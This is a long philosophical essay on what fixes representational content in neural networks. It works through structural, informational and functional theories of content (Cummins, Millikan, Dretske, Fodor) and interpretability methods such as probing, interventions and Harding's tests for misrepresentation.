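Now suppose this problem is settled. The target is the railway line, the only relation that counts among the states is the order of activation, and each state goes with a particular station. The network is in s4 when the train is at A, in s3 at B, in s2 at C and in s1 at D. Has the network represented the order of the stations correctly?

The representation puts every station in the right place if higher activation means "further west", but it has the line backwards if lower activation does. Neither convention is more natural than the other. A rule that settles which feature of a representation stands for which feature of the thing represented is called a projection rule. Whether the representation is accurate depends on this rule, and neither the thing represented nor the order of activation determines which rule applies.

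This is a small version of Millikan's objection to the chess example. She also finds it odd that, because Cummins doesn't take the rule from the part of the system that reads the representation, an application could be correct even though the system breaks down when it tries to use the representation. The system would be like a traveller who gets lost because she holds an accurate map upside down. In Millikan's own theory, the consumer supplies the rule, because natural selection or learning has fitted it to read items of a certain kind in a certain way.

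Cummins's book contains the beginnings of an answer. He sometimes writes of a representational scheme, a whole system of possible representations, and he distinguishes a matrix's content in the program's scheme from its content in ours. The program's scheme could supply the projection rule. The entry POS(2,6) = B would represent a bishop on row 2, column 6, whether the program applies the matrix to the current position or to the position after M. Content would then still be independent of how the program uses a matrix on any one occasion, which is all that the possibility of error requires.

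But something has to make this the program's scheme. If the first number gave the column and the second gave the row, the same matrix would depict a different position. The obvious reason for saying that the program uses the row-first scheme is that its routines treat the first number as the row. That is a fact about use, even if it holds for the whole program and not just for one occasion. Cummins himself imagines a critic who says that we can see what the matrix represents to us but not what it represents to the program, and he admits that appealing to what we can see would not persuade this critic. Millikan seems to be right that structure cannot determine content without a way of reading it.

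Millikan also thinks that Cummins looks for structure in the wrong place. Cummins is mostly interested in the structure inside a single representation, such as the arrangement of entries in a matrix. In many schemes, the important structure lies in the relations between possible representations. Honeybees dance to show other bees where to find nectar, and rotating a dance by 20 degrees shifts the direction it indicates by 20 degrees relative to the sun. A single dance need not look like a landscape. No part of it varies to stand for the sun, the hive or the nectar, because these are the same for every dance.

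Neural networks are closer to the bees than to the chess program in this respect. Researchers describe a pattern of activations as a point in a space, and a single point has very little structure to compare with a board or a city. The correspondences they report hold between many points and many things. For example, places near each other may correspond to points near each other.

### Exploited correspondences

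Most philosophers who base representation on structure, including Nicholas Shea, Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, now add that the system must exploit the correspondence. The details differ, but Williams finds broad agreement that the system must succeed at some task because one of its components corresponds in structure to things that matter for the task, so that a worse match would make it less successful.

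Williams, who draws mainly on Shea, divides exploitation into two conditions. The first is causal sensitivity, which means that later processing must respond to the internal relation in question. Shea's example is the colour of neurons. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in hue, and under some mapping their hues correspond to a relation among things around her. The hues still don't represent that relation, because nothing in the brain responds to differences in hue.

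The same condition rules out R* here. Suppose the railway network has a later unit that compares the activations for two stations and signals "east" when the second is higher. This unit responds to the order of the activations, not to the list of pairs that defines R*. It also supplies a projection rule, because it treats higher activation as further east. If another network contained a lookup table that responded to exactly the pairs in R*, then R* would matter in that network. The condition therefore requires facts about what the rest of the system responds to, not a general theory of which relations are natural.

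It is important that the system responds to the relation, not only to the things related. Many experiments on language models change one pattern of activations and observe the output. This shows that later layers use that pattern, but not that they use its distance or direction from other patterns. Williams thinks an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick comes closer to showing this. They gave language models questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?", after an example about France, and found that certain layers added a particular vector, or list of numbers, to the activations. Without this vector, the model would have answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". The same vector worked for other countries. When the experimenters added it to activations that would have led to "China", for example, the model answered "Beijing".

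In many cases the addition only moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 37% of cases it did nothing. Williams also has to go beyond the experiment to connect it with structural correspondence. He suggests, while admitting this is speculative, that the model works out the offset from "France" to "Paris" and then applies the same offset to "Poland". If so, later processing depends on a relation between points. But a network that uses offsets may not use other relations, such as distance or whether one region contains another, so experimenters would have to test each relation separately.

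The second condition, success relevance, is that the structure on the other side of the correspondence must matter to the system's success. Distances in the activation space of a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, and the frog's brain might even be causally sensitive to those activation distances. But the asteroids make no difference to whether the frog catches flies, so the match explains nothing about its success.

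The best-known case that seems to meet both conditions is that of place cells in the mammalian hippocampus. Each place cell is most active when the animal is in a particular place. Cells for neighboring places have strongly excitatory connections and tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity corresponds to the layout of the places. Several models of route planning suggest that the brain can run this network offline, when the animal isn't moving through those places, and use the links between cells to find the shortest path to a goal. If these models are right, processing depends on the links, and the animal finds its way because the links match the layout.

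Success relevance also helps with a problem that the asteroid example understates: a structure inside a system may correspond to one thing only because that thing corresponds to another. The stations on the railway line come in the same order in the printed timetable, so any states that match the track will also match the timetable. The network's success depends on the order along the track if its task is to stop the train at the next platform, but on the printed order if its task is to reproduce the timetable. One could tell the tasks apart by asking what would count as a mistake if the company moved a station without reprinting the timetable, even though nothing inside the network would have changed. Williams raises the same worry about language models, since their internal states might match colours only because they match the statistics of colour words. He uses the training process to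 determine which task a model performs.

Cummins would object to the whole repair. In his view, a rat's map of its surroundings is useful because it is isomorphic to them, not the other way around. He uses this point against theories that count the map as a representation only if it has a history of natural selection. Since the isomorphism alone explains why the map is useful, requiring that history would make the map's status as a representation irrelevant to the explanation.

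Cummins is right that the match explains the rat's success, and defenders of exploitation don't deny it. But they need a way to say which match explains it, because the rat's brain is isomorphic to indefinitely many other things under one mapping or another, and almost none of those isomorphisms help it find food. If Cummins says that the relevant isomorphism is the one that guides the rat through its surroundings, he has appealed to exploitation himself.

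### Content that nobody can use yet

A more difficult objection is that a representation can have unexploited content, which is content that the system containing it is currently unable to exploit. Cummins and several colleagues argue in *Representation and unexploited content* (2006) that a theory of content has to allow for this if it is to support explanations in cognitive science, and that teleosemantic theories, which base content on functions, cannot allow for it. They suspect that philosophers have overlooked unexploited content partly because they confuse representing with indicating, and partly because they think of representation as reference.

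*More about Error* has an example from Galileo, who used the areas of geometrical figures to represent distances. Vertical lengths stand for time and horizontal lengths for velocity. A body that moves at a steady velocity v for a time t travels a distance vt, which is the area of a rectangle with sides v and t. If the body starts from rest and accelerates uniformly to v, the distance is ½vt, the area of a right triangle. If the acceleration isn't uniform, the sloping side of the triangle becomes a curve, and the area is still the distance. But mathematicians of the time, working with straightedge-and-compass geometry, had no way to compare such an area with others. On Cummins's account, the figure represented the distance even though they couldn't exploit it yet.

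Cummins distinguishes learning that gives a system better representations from learning to make better use of the ones it already has. A child who has had a map on her wall for years may learn one day that closely packed contour lines mean a steep hill. It seems natural to say she has discovered something the map showed all along. If content required exploitation by the child, the map would have acquired new content for her when she learned to read it, and her earlier failure to notice the hill would not have been a failure to use information she had. Cummins also mentions a case from neural networks, Paul Smolensky's way of using activation patterns to represent complex hierarchical structures such as the grammatical trees of sentences. For some years it was an open question whether networks could exploit this scheme.

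A defender of exploitation can accept much of this. In Galileo's figure, people already read one side as time and the other as velocity. Given those two rules, the area has to match the distance without a further rule. So use can supply the projection rules for a scheme, and the scheme can then have consequences that its users cannot work out. The neuron colours are different because no use of them has ever supplied a rule for reading them.

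Many cases between these two are less clear. Suppose that the activations in the railway network were also proportional to the distances between the stations, but later layers used only their order. A rule that translates higher activation as "further east" doesn't give distances in kilometres, so reading the distances would require a new rule. On Cummins's view, the network represents the distances anyway. On the compromise just described, it doesn't, and a researcher who finds them with a probe has found information available to her, not content the network already has. Experimenters who insist on interventions before they speak of representation are in effect requiring that the network exploit the structure.

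### How complicated may the map be?

Newman's objection is a practical problem in interpretability research, the study of how trained networks work inside. A probe maps activations to the states of something else, and the experimenter decides how complicated the mapping may be. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, and the probe can be any function, then for any property of the input, some probe will recover it by listing the right answer for each pattern. Control tasks and comparisons with random networks partly guard against this.

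Interventions might seem to solve the problem, but with an unrestricted map they don't. An intervention can test the claim that a network carries out a certain algorithm. The experimenter maps the network's states to the values of the algorithm's variables, changes a state, and checks whether the output changes as it would if she had changed the variable. Suppose the railway network has a final layer that names the station, so that s1 leads to "A", s2 to "B" and so on. Here are two algorithms that would give the same answers:

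1. Work out whether the train is in the western or the eastern half, then whether it is at the first or the second station of that half.
2. Work out whether the train is at an end station or a middle station, then whether it is on the western or the eastern side.

To test the first, the experimenter changes "western half" to "eastern half" and leaves the other variable alone. This should turn A into C and B into D. She replaces s1 with s3 and s2 with s4, and the network names the right stations. To test the second, she changes "end" to "middle", which should turn A into B and D into C. She replaces s1 with s2 and s4 with s3, and the network is right again. Both algorithms pass every test of this kind, yet the final layer may be only a table with four entries. They pass because the experimenter can choose the replacement for each state separately.

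Sutter and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2025, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched with any algorithm, so we learn nothing about the network from the existence of a match. The dilemma is that researchers usually avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, but a network may encode some things in a way that no linear map can capture.

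The linear restriction requires that the same change in a variable always make the same addition to the activations. In the railway example, only the first algorithm meets this restriction. A change from the western half to the eastern half always adds 2 to the activation, and a change from the first station of a half to the second always adds 1. In the second algorithm, a change from "end" to "middle" adds 1 at station A but subtracts 1 at station D. The same restriction favours "mine" and "yours" over "black" and "white" in Othello-GPT. Edits based on either set of labels worked about equally well, so their success alone could not show which labels were better.

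Besides convenience, one reason to favour linear maps is that each unit in a network starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so a later unit can read a linearly encoded property in a single step. But several layers can compute functions that no weighted sum can, and a network might well use an encoding that takes three layers to decode. Linearity is therefore too strict a condition on what a network can represent, though it is a sensible place to start looking.

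The causal sensitivity condition provides a better limit. The map should treat two activation patterns as alike, or as differing in a certain way, only if the later layers respond to them accordingly. The network's own processing then determines which maps are too complicated. The limit varies between networks, since a deep network can untangle encodings that a shallow one can't. Researchers can test for it by building the map on some cases and trying it on others. A map fitted to each case separately can match all the results so far, but it can't predict new ones. Li and colleagues' edits did well on this test, because they trained their probes on positions from ordinary games and the edits also worked on positions that cannot occur in a game.

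A map can still carry over to new cases more or less well, and nobody has said how well it must do so. No limit on the map can settle everything about content. If later layers treat higher activation as "further along", that rules out R* and the reversed order of stations, but it fits the track and the timetable equally well.

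## Content from information and use

A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she helped to cause it by being in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this case to explain why philosophers such as Dennis Stampe turned in the 1970s from likeness to causes. Causes might also determine whether a network represents the railway track or the timetable. If the network gets its input from sensors on the rails, its states depend on where the stations are and not on what the company prints.

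The simplest causal theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. In 1981, Fred Dretske developed a more careful version that bases content on the information a state carries.

### Carrying information

Philosophers define carrying information in terms of probabilities, but they disagree about which probabilities matter. Suppose a network watches a field through a camera, and one of its internal states, K, usually occurs when a cow is in view. Here are the counts for 1,000 occasions:

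| In the field | Occasions | Occasions on which K occurs |
|---|---|---|
| A cow | 100 | 90 |
| A horse on a dark night | 20 | 10 |
| Neither | 880 | 0 |

K occurs 100 times, 90 of them with a cow in view and 10 with a horse on a dark night, so the probability of a cow given K is 0.9. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives Dretske's definition, on which a state carries the information that p only if the probability of p given the state is 1, assuming certain background conditions. K therefore doesn't carry the information that there is a cow, but it does carry the information that there is either a cow or a horse on a dark night, because one or the other is present every time.

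A weaker definition, which Marius Usher favoured, requires only that the state make p more probable. K meets this definition for a cow, because it raises the probability of a cow from 0.1 to 0.9. But K also meets it for a horse on a dark night, raising that probability from 0.02 to 0.1, and for one or the other, raising that probability from 0.12 to 1.

Machine learning researchers mostly use mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

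I(Z; K) = H(Z) − H(Z | K)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z in bits, and H(Z | K) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning whether K has occurred. Before we look at the network, the uncertainty about whether there is a cow is 0.47 bits, and learning whether K has occurred reduces it by 0.34 bits. The uncertainty about whether there is a cow or a horse on a dark night is 0.53 bits, and learning whether K has occurred reduces it by 0.39 bits.

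### The disjunction problem and the distance problem

On all of these definitions, "cow or horse on a dark night" fits the figures better than "cow" as the meaning of K. If K means that, the network makes no mistake about horses in the dark, though most people would say that K means "cow" and that the network sometimes mistakes a horse for one. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem in 1984, and the earlier examples of the frog and the bee illustrate it.

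The disjunction problem can arise even when nobody has made a mistake. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may cause a person to think of dogs, but the thought isn't about the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* use this case to separate the disjunction problem from the problem of false belief. A theory of content therefore has to exclude some causes that don't involve error.

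The distance problem, or distality problem, concerns causes at different points along one chain. A cow reflects a pattern of light, the light forms an image on the camera's sensor, and the image leads to K. Suppose K occurs when, and only when, the sensor has a certain kind of image. Then the probability of the image given K is 1, so by Dretske's definition K carries information about the image. If K represents the image, there is no error when a horse triggers K, because the image really was there.

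One might count only the information a state carries in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. Dretske similarly tied content to the information a state carries during a learning period. If no horse appeared in the dark while the network was learning, then K carried the information that there was a cow, and K can be mistaken when a horse causes it later. But a horse in the dark would have caused K during the learning period too, and it seems odd that K's content should depend on whether one happened to appear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the sensor image is also present in normal conditions, so counting only those conditions doesn't solve the distance problem.

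Another idea is that K represents the cause that makes K most probable. The probability of K is 0.9 given a cow, 0.5 given a horse on a dark night, and 0.83 given one or the other (100 occasions out of 120). This rule picks the cow over the disjunction, which solves the disjunction problem. But it picks the sensor image over the cow, because the probability of K given the image is 1. Whatever the numbers, if cows affect K only through the image, a cow can never predict K better than the image does. Picking the cause that is most probable given K doesn't help with the disjunction problem, because "cow or horse on a dark night" can never be less probable than "cow".

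Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, show that this difficulty is general. They tested eight theories that determine content from probabilities and causal relations alone, and 240 combinations of those theories. Some can solve the disjunction problem and others the distance problem, but none can solve both. The test was lenient, because a theory passed if it gave the right answer for even one possible set of probabilities. A theory of content therefore seems to need something besides correlations.

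### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, first published in *Psychosemantics* (1987), relies on some causal connections depending on others. Horses on dark nights cause K only because they look like cows, and cows cause K. If cows stopped causing K, these horses would stop causing it too. But if the horses stopped, perhaps because the owner installed a better camera, cows would still cause it. K means "cow" because the horses' connection with K depends on the cows' connection, and not the other way round. The dependence holds between general laws rather than particular events, so *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* describes it as "asymmetric dependence between nomic relations" ("nomic" means law-like).

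The distance problem is harder for this theory. If sensor images stopped causing K, cows would stop causing it too, which suggests that K is about images. Fodor replied that no particular kind of image is essential. A cow can face the camera or turn its back, and one of these images could stop causing K while the others still caused it. He argued that the possible images form an open-ended collection, so there is no single law about images for the law about cows to depend on. This is more convincing for people, who can also recognise a cow by its moo, than for a network that detects cows only through a fixed grid of pixels. There are finitely many ways to fill such a grid, and in principle one could list those that cause K.

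The main objection to Fodor's theory is that it doesn't explain why the dependence runs in the direction he needs. There is more than one way to stop cows from causing K. If we altered the network so that it no longer responded to cow shapes, horses in the dark would stop causing K too. But if we left the network alone and bred cows that looked quite different, the horses would still cause K. Fodor needs the first kind of change to be the relevant one. The natural reason for choosing it is that K means "cow" and a horse causes K only by being mistaken for a cow, but this assumes the content that the theory was supposed to explain.

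Fodor answered that the dependence only has to hold, and that his theory needn't explain why it does. This is consistent, but it makes it hard to tell what a state means without already having an opinion about its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same weakness throughout this family of theories, whose attempts to pick out the right causes "threaten to smuggle in semantic elements".

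### Harding's three conditions

Even if philosophers agreed on a theory of representation, experimenters would need a way to apply it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns conditions that many theories share into tests on a network. She offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a complete definition.

Harding divides a network at some layer. The upstream part turns an input s into a list of activations, h(s), and the downstream part turns h(s) into an output. The network performs a task D, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. The pattern of activations h(D) is the collection of all the lists h(s), one for each input. It represents a property Z, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, if three conditions hold:

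1. Information: h(D) carries information about Z.
2. Use: the system uses this information to perform D.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to misrepresent Z for some input s.

The information belongs to the whole collection of activation lists because a single list is informative only relative to a way of decoding it, and activations that are the same for every input carry no information about the input.

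To test whether activations carry information about a property Z, an experimenter trains a probe to predict Z from them and measures its average loss on new inputs. The loss can't be lower, on average, than the uncertainty about Z that remains once the activations are known, so a low loss puts a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and Z. For example, if half the words are nouns and half are verbs, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. An average loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits of information about whether a word is a noun or a verb.

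**Testing for use.** The experimenter removes the information about Z, leaves everything else in the activations unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the downstream part decodes the information, so it isn't clear what removing it would involve. Harding's solution is to let probes stand in for the downstream part. She considers every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in, for instance because it is linear and no larger than it needs to be. An intervention a removes information about Z if it makes all of these probes less certain:

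H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

It must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. Harding calls an intervention that does both an ablate intervention.

Removing information from a model shows that the model was using it only if the output gets worse in the way one would expect. A referee gave Harding the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead predicts "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, its output may be worse, but it still distinguishes singular from plural, so the experimenter must have disturbed something else.

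To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter changes the activations so that all the stand-in probes move towards the true label, again leaving other properties alone. Harding calls this a correct intervention. If it improves the output in the expected way, then h(s) misrepresented Z. The experiment therefore tests for error in Cummins's sense, a mismatch between the state and what it was supposed to fit.

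### An example

Harding's example uses BERT, a language model trained first to fill in missing words and then to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. Suppose it wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. Harding describes how to check this but doesn't report an experiment, so the figures here are made up.

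First, the researcher trains probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations at one layer. The probes do well on new sentences, so the activations carry information about part of speech. For "waltzes", the probes assign "verb" a probability of 0.9. Even if this prediction is wrong, it doesn't count against the information condition, which concerns the whole set of inputs. Harding measures the information in a single h(s) by how certain the probes are, whether or not they are right.

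Next, the researcher takes sentences that BERT classifies correctly and whose grammar depends on whether a word is a noun or a verb. She changes the activations until the probes give each possibility a probability of 0.5. If BERT's confidence in the right answer drops from 0.95 to 0.6, it was probably using the information. She should also try sentences where the distinction doesn't matter. If BERT does worse on these too, the intervention has probably damaged information about something else.

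Finally, she returns to the waltzes and changes the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, without changing their readings for other properties, such as the tense of "danced". If BERT's probability for "grammatical" rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the activations had misrepresented the word. If it doesn't rise, the suggested explanation is wrong, at least for this layer.

### Why Harding stipulates the task

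All of this requires a standard for what counts as a better output. Harding sets the standard by stipulating the task. On Shea's theory, which she draws on, the standard would depend on the behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised in the system. Harding notes that this behaviour is hard to identify for a language model, because developers train it in several stages with different objectives, and people then use it for tasks it was never trained to do.

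Harding also has a practical reason. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's states can be about the world, apart from how people interpret them. This is often called the grounding problem, and she wants a method that doesn't depend on solving it. Even if we knew that a model could represent the world, we would still have to find out which features it represented. And if no task were really the model's own, engineers would still need a principled way to find and change the states that explain its behaviour.

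A drawback of defining error by task is that the same activations can be an error under one task but not under another. Suppose a writer has mistakenly written "the key to the cabinets are missing", and a language model has processed the text up to "cabinets". Probes decode the subject as plural, and the model predicts "are". Changing the activations to encode "singular" makes "is" more likely. If the task is to continue sentences grammatically, this change improves the output, so the original activations misrepresented the subject. But the change makes the output worse if the task is to predict what this writer wrote, and under that task the original activations did not misrepresent the subject.

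### What a successful probe can show

A powerful probe may itself compute a property instead of finding it in the activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that even if Othello-GPT kept only a record of the moves, a probe could learn the rules from its own training examples and work out the state of the board.

Mutual information cannot distinguish this probe from one that finds the board already there. No computation can add information about the board to what the list of moves contains, so by this measure the input is at least as informative as any layer of the network. But a network can change how easy the information is to extract, so *Conditional probing* (2021) measures the information that a chosen family of probes can extract beyond some baseline. The result still depends on the choice of probe and on details such as the optimiser and the probe's initial weights. *DirectProbe*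 (2021) therefore proposes examining the activation space without training a probe, for example by measuring how far apart the regions for different labels are.

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) use random labels to identify probes that can memorise. Harding interprets them as a way to choose probes that are better stand-ins for the network's later layers. If those layers don't decode a word's part of speech by memorising a list, a probe that could do so is a poor stand-in for them. This interpretation makes it clearer that control tasks assume the later layers don't memorise, though they might memorise some things. A control task also doesn't show whether a probe has worked out the property by a rule, because a probe too small to memorise thousands of random labels might still be large enough to learn something simple about grammar.

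Harding also points out that probes can be used to locate information. A very simple probe may be best for finding the layer where a property is easiest to read, even if later layers decode it in a more complicated way. A researcher who wants to know how the network uses the property may then need a different probe.

A further problem, raised in recent work, is that a larger network offers more chances to find a correlation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 after finding that as models grow, even models of different kinds become more alike in which inputs they treat as similar. The hypothesis is that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that accidental correlations also multiply as models grow. When they corrected for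 this, much of the apparent convergence disappeared, though some similarities at a more local level remained.

Their correction applies to comparisons between models, so it doesn't directly undermine a result like the one for Othello-GPT, which rests on probes, a comparison with random weights and interventions. But Landau and Keren conclude more generally that evidence of this kind cannot solve the disjunction problem. If two networks agreed perfectly on which scenes are similar, and both grouped horses on dark nights with cows, we couldn't tell from their agreement whether they shared a concept that includes those horses or were both mistaking them for cows.

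### What a successful intervention can show

The use condition requires an intervention that changes one property and nothing else. In practice, no one can train a probe for every property, and any change to a list of activations will usually affect several properties. Harding compares three common methods with her ideal.

One method copies activations from another sentence that differs only in the property of interest. This works well for artificial examples, but such pairs are hard to find for most sentences. The method also assumes that the network represents the second sentence correctly, so researchers can't use it to test whether the network does.

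A second method, iterative null space projection, trains a linear probe to predict a property, deletes the directions the probe uses, and repeats until no linear probe can predict the property. Later layers may still recover it non-linearly. The deletion can also remove information about other properties that share some of those directions.

The third method is gradient descent on the activations, which Li and colleagues used for Othello. Nothing in the basic procedure stops it from changing other properties. Harding suggests adding a penalty for each property Y that should stay the same:

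L = CE(true Z, g_Z(h′)) + Σ λ_Y · CE(g_Y(h), g_Y(h′))

Here h is the original list of activations, h′ is the edited one, CE is the probe's loss, and λ_Y is the weight given to property Y. The first term moves the reading for Z towards the desired label, and the others keep the readings for the remaining properties unchanged. In Othello, one could edit the reading for a single square and penalise changes to the readings for the other 63.

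An intervention may also fail to change the output even though the network uses the information, because later layers have a back-up mechanism, or it may push the activations so far from their usual values that the network behaves strangely. Harding suggests looking at how the prediction changes layer by layer, not only at the final output.

In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a case in which the output changes exactly as expected but for the wrong reason. The method in question is subspace patching, which copies only some directions of the activations from one run of a network to another. A network with three hidden units is enough to show the problem. Its input x is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and its output should be the same number:

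h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 2·h2 + h3

For a plural subject, the activations of units 1, 2 and 3 are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For a singular subject, the activations are (−1, 0, −1). Unit 1 carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural, but the output doesn't depend on unit 1. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0, so only unit 3 determines it.

An experimenter takes the direction in which units 1 and 2 increase together and copies the value along it from the singular case to the plural one. This subtracts 1 from both units and gives (0, −1, 1). The output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, which is the answer for a singular subject. The patch changed the output through unit 2, which the network does not normally use, while unit 3 kept its plural value. The experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network stores number along this direction.

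Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the criterion Makelov and colleagues used to identify such illusions would also rule out explanations that seem good, and that the illusions reported in real language models came from how the experimenters had trained and evaluated their patches. Even if they are right about the language models, the small network shows that a successful patch does not prove that the network normally uses the patched direction. Sutter and colleagues' 2025 result makes this worry more serious, because it shows that an intervention study with unrestricted maps can succeed with any algorithm.

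Harding's conditions would reveal the mistake in the small network. She requires the patch to change the output of every plausible probe, and a probe that reads unit 3 still outputs "plural" after the patch. To meet this requirement, the experimenter would have to change units 1 and 3 together and leave unit 2 at 0, which produces activations the network has for singular subjects. In a large network nobody can check every probe, so Harding recommends training several and treating them as a sample. The evidence for use is therefore a matter of degree, and it is stronger when different probes agree and when the edited activations resemble ones that occur naturally.

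Philosophers disagree about how much these results establish. In the version published in 2026, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* concludes that probing and intervention studies, along with other evidence, strongly support the claim that language models represent the world. Landau and Keren think such strong claims first need an account of what determines content.

### Does interpretability have an account of error?

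Two years after Harding's paper, the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen argued in a dialogue, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (2025), that most interpretability research still ignored misrepresentation. They observed that researchers typically look for a pattern of activations that occurs when, and only when, some feature is present. They compared this approach with the early theories of Dretske and others, which ran into the disjunction problem.

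In their example, a network that removes noise from pictures has an activation pattern for horses. A picture of a cow at night sometimes triggers the pattern, and the network fills in a horse. A researcher looking for a perfect correlate of horses would pass over this pattern. Or she might call it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, when it has one meaning and sometimes activates by mistake. On this view, some of the apparent untidiness of trained networks could be ordinary error.

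The charge is fair against studies that rely on correlation alone. Interventions test more than correlation, but they don't supply a standard of correctness either, as the edits to Othello-GPT showed. Harding's third condition does, and it can be applied to the camera in the field. Suppose the network's task is to name the animal, and on a dark night it labels a horse "cow". The experimenter changes the activations so that the probes' output is "horse". If the network then gives the right answer, K was a misrepresentation.

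Reading K as "cow" explains both the usual successes and this failure. If K meant "cow or horse on a dark night", it would already have been correct, leaving nothing to change and the wrong answer unexplained. The same argument favours "cow" over "cow-like image on the sensor", since the image was there and the answer was still wrong. Harding's condition therefore gives experimenters a reason to prefer one content to another, which neither information nor use provides. *Representation in large language models* drops the condition and so loses this advantage.

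However, the argument depends on the task. If the task is to raise an alarm when any large animal comes near the fence, the alarm for the horse was correct. Changing "cow" to "horse" wouldn't improve the output, and "cow or horse on a dark night" would explain the network's performance just as well. Harding concedes that her conditions do little to explain what makes content determinate. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can separate them, she accepts that there may be no fact about which one the network represents.

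Petersen also asks for a state that is wrong "by its own lights", and not only by an observer's standard. A false sentence in an encyclopedia misleads only because readers take it as a claim about the world. He thinks the same may be true of a language model that outputs "the earth is flat", since it may be predicting the next words perfectly well. A comment below the dialogue suggests using the system's own predictions as the standard. On this proposal, taking a cow for a horse is a mistake if it leads to false expectations about what a torch will reveal. This gives a next-word predictor a standard of its own, but only for what the text will say. If the writer also took the cow for a horse, the network may predict the rest of the story better by making the same mistake.

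Wentworth and Petersen look to functions for the missing standard. A heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails to do so, and perhaps an activation pattern can have the function of representing horses even when a cow triggers it. Researchers would then have to study what training selected the pattern for, as well as what it does in the finished network. Wentworth doesn't commit to this account of functions but says it at least addresses misrepresentation. It would also replace Harding's stipulation with a fact about the network's history, provided that training gives a network only one task.

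## What fixes the target

Cummins also bases targets on functions. In his account, a target depends on both the function of the mechanism that produces the representation and the state of the world at the time. The variable CURRENT_POSITION in the chess program keeps the same function throughout a game, but its target changes with every move.

For Cummins, the target is what the system's design assumes it will find when it looks up the representation. He does not define it as whatever the system needs to represent to succeed, because success depends on many other things, so there may be no representation that would bring it. A program can also succeed by luck, for example by rejecting a bad move only because it has the wrong matrix of the position that would follow. If the target were whatever brings success, that matrix would be correct.

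Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, discusses where this design assumption comes from, using a program she once wrote to average five grades. Its loop ran once too often, so the program divided the sum of the grades by 6. For the grades 67, 98, 87, 56 and 71, it gave an average of 63.2 instead of 75.8. If "function" means the mathematical function that a program computes, the function of the variable Average was to hold the sum divided by 6, and nothing went wrong. But "function" can also mean purpose, and the program failed to achieve the purpose of Average, which was to hold the average grade. Cummins needs this second sense, because only purposes leave room for error. However, the purpose of Average came from Johnson, and a theory meant to explain representation in natural terms can't rely on a programmer's intentions.

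Johnson reports that Cummins was not satisfied with borrowing an existing theory of functions. Most of these theories assign functions to types of things or events, based on what they normally do. But Cummins needs a function for each use of a representation, because the same matrix can have a different target every time.

An idea from Millikan's 1984 book may help. In her example, a chameleon has a mechanism whose function is to match its skin to whatever it is sitting on. If it sits on a tablecloth of a colour that no chameleon has ever encountered, this general function and the particular situation together give the mechanism a new, specific function, which is to produce that colour. In the same way, the intender for the position after M could have one general function and a new target for each M.

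### What an intender could be in a transformer

Johnson knew what Average was for because she had named it and written the code around it. Nobody names the variables in a trained network or assigns jobs to its parts. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network called SmartCredit, which gives a bank customer named Lucie a credit score of 550. It has ten layers of 128 units. Lucie points to the number 13,483 in the output of a unit in the middle and asks what it means. The bank insists it doesn't mean anything by itself. The developers chose the general design, the training data and the way of scoring mistakes, but the training algorithm set the weights on the network's roughly 150,000 connections. No one decided what that unit would do.

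Transformers do contain something like a variable. For each item in the sequence, a transformer has a list of activations that runs through all the layers, often called the residual stream. Attention heads and small feed-forward networks read from this list and add their results to it. If an early component adds a vector d, multiplied by a number a, to the list x, and a later component takes a weighted sum of the list with weights r, then:

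new list = x + a·d

what the later component reads = r·x + a(r·d)

If r·d is 0, the addition makes no difference to the later component. Otherwise, what the later component reads depends on a. So a subspace, or set of directions, that some components write to and others read from could work like CURRENT_POSITION, and the components that write to it could be the intender. The directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on a given square are an obvious place to look in Othello-GPT.

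The comparison with a variable is imperfect because a program normally replaces a variable's old value, while a transformer's components add to what is already in the list. Several components may write to one subspace, and one component may write to several. A network may also use more directions than the list has dimensions. The directions then overlap, so writing along one slightly changes what components read along others. An intender in a transformer may therefore be a loose group of components, some of which also belong to other intenders.

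Even a complete diagram of these connections would leave out the function that makes a mechanism an intender. It might show that a number passes from layer 3 to layer 5, but not what the number is supposed to match. Philosophers have looked for the source of this function in the system's history, in what the parts that read the number require to work properly, and in the people who build or use the system.

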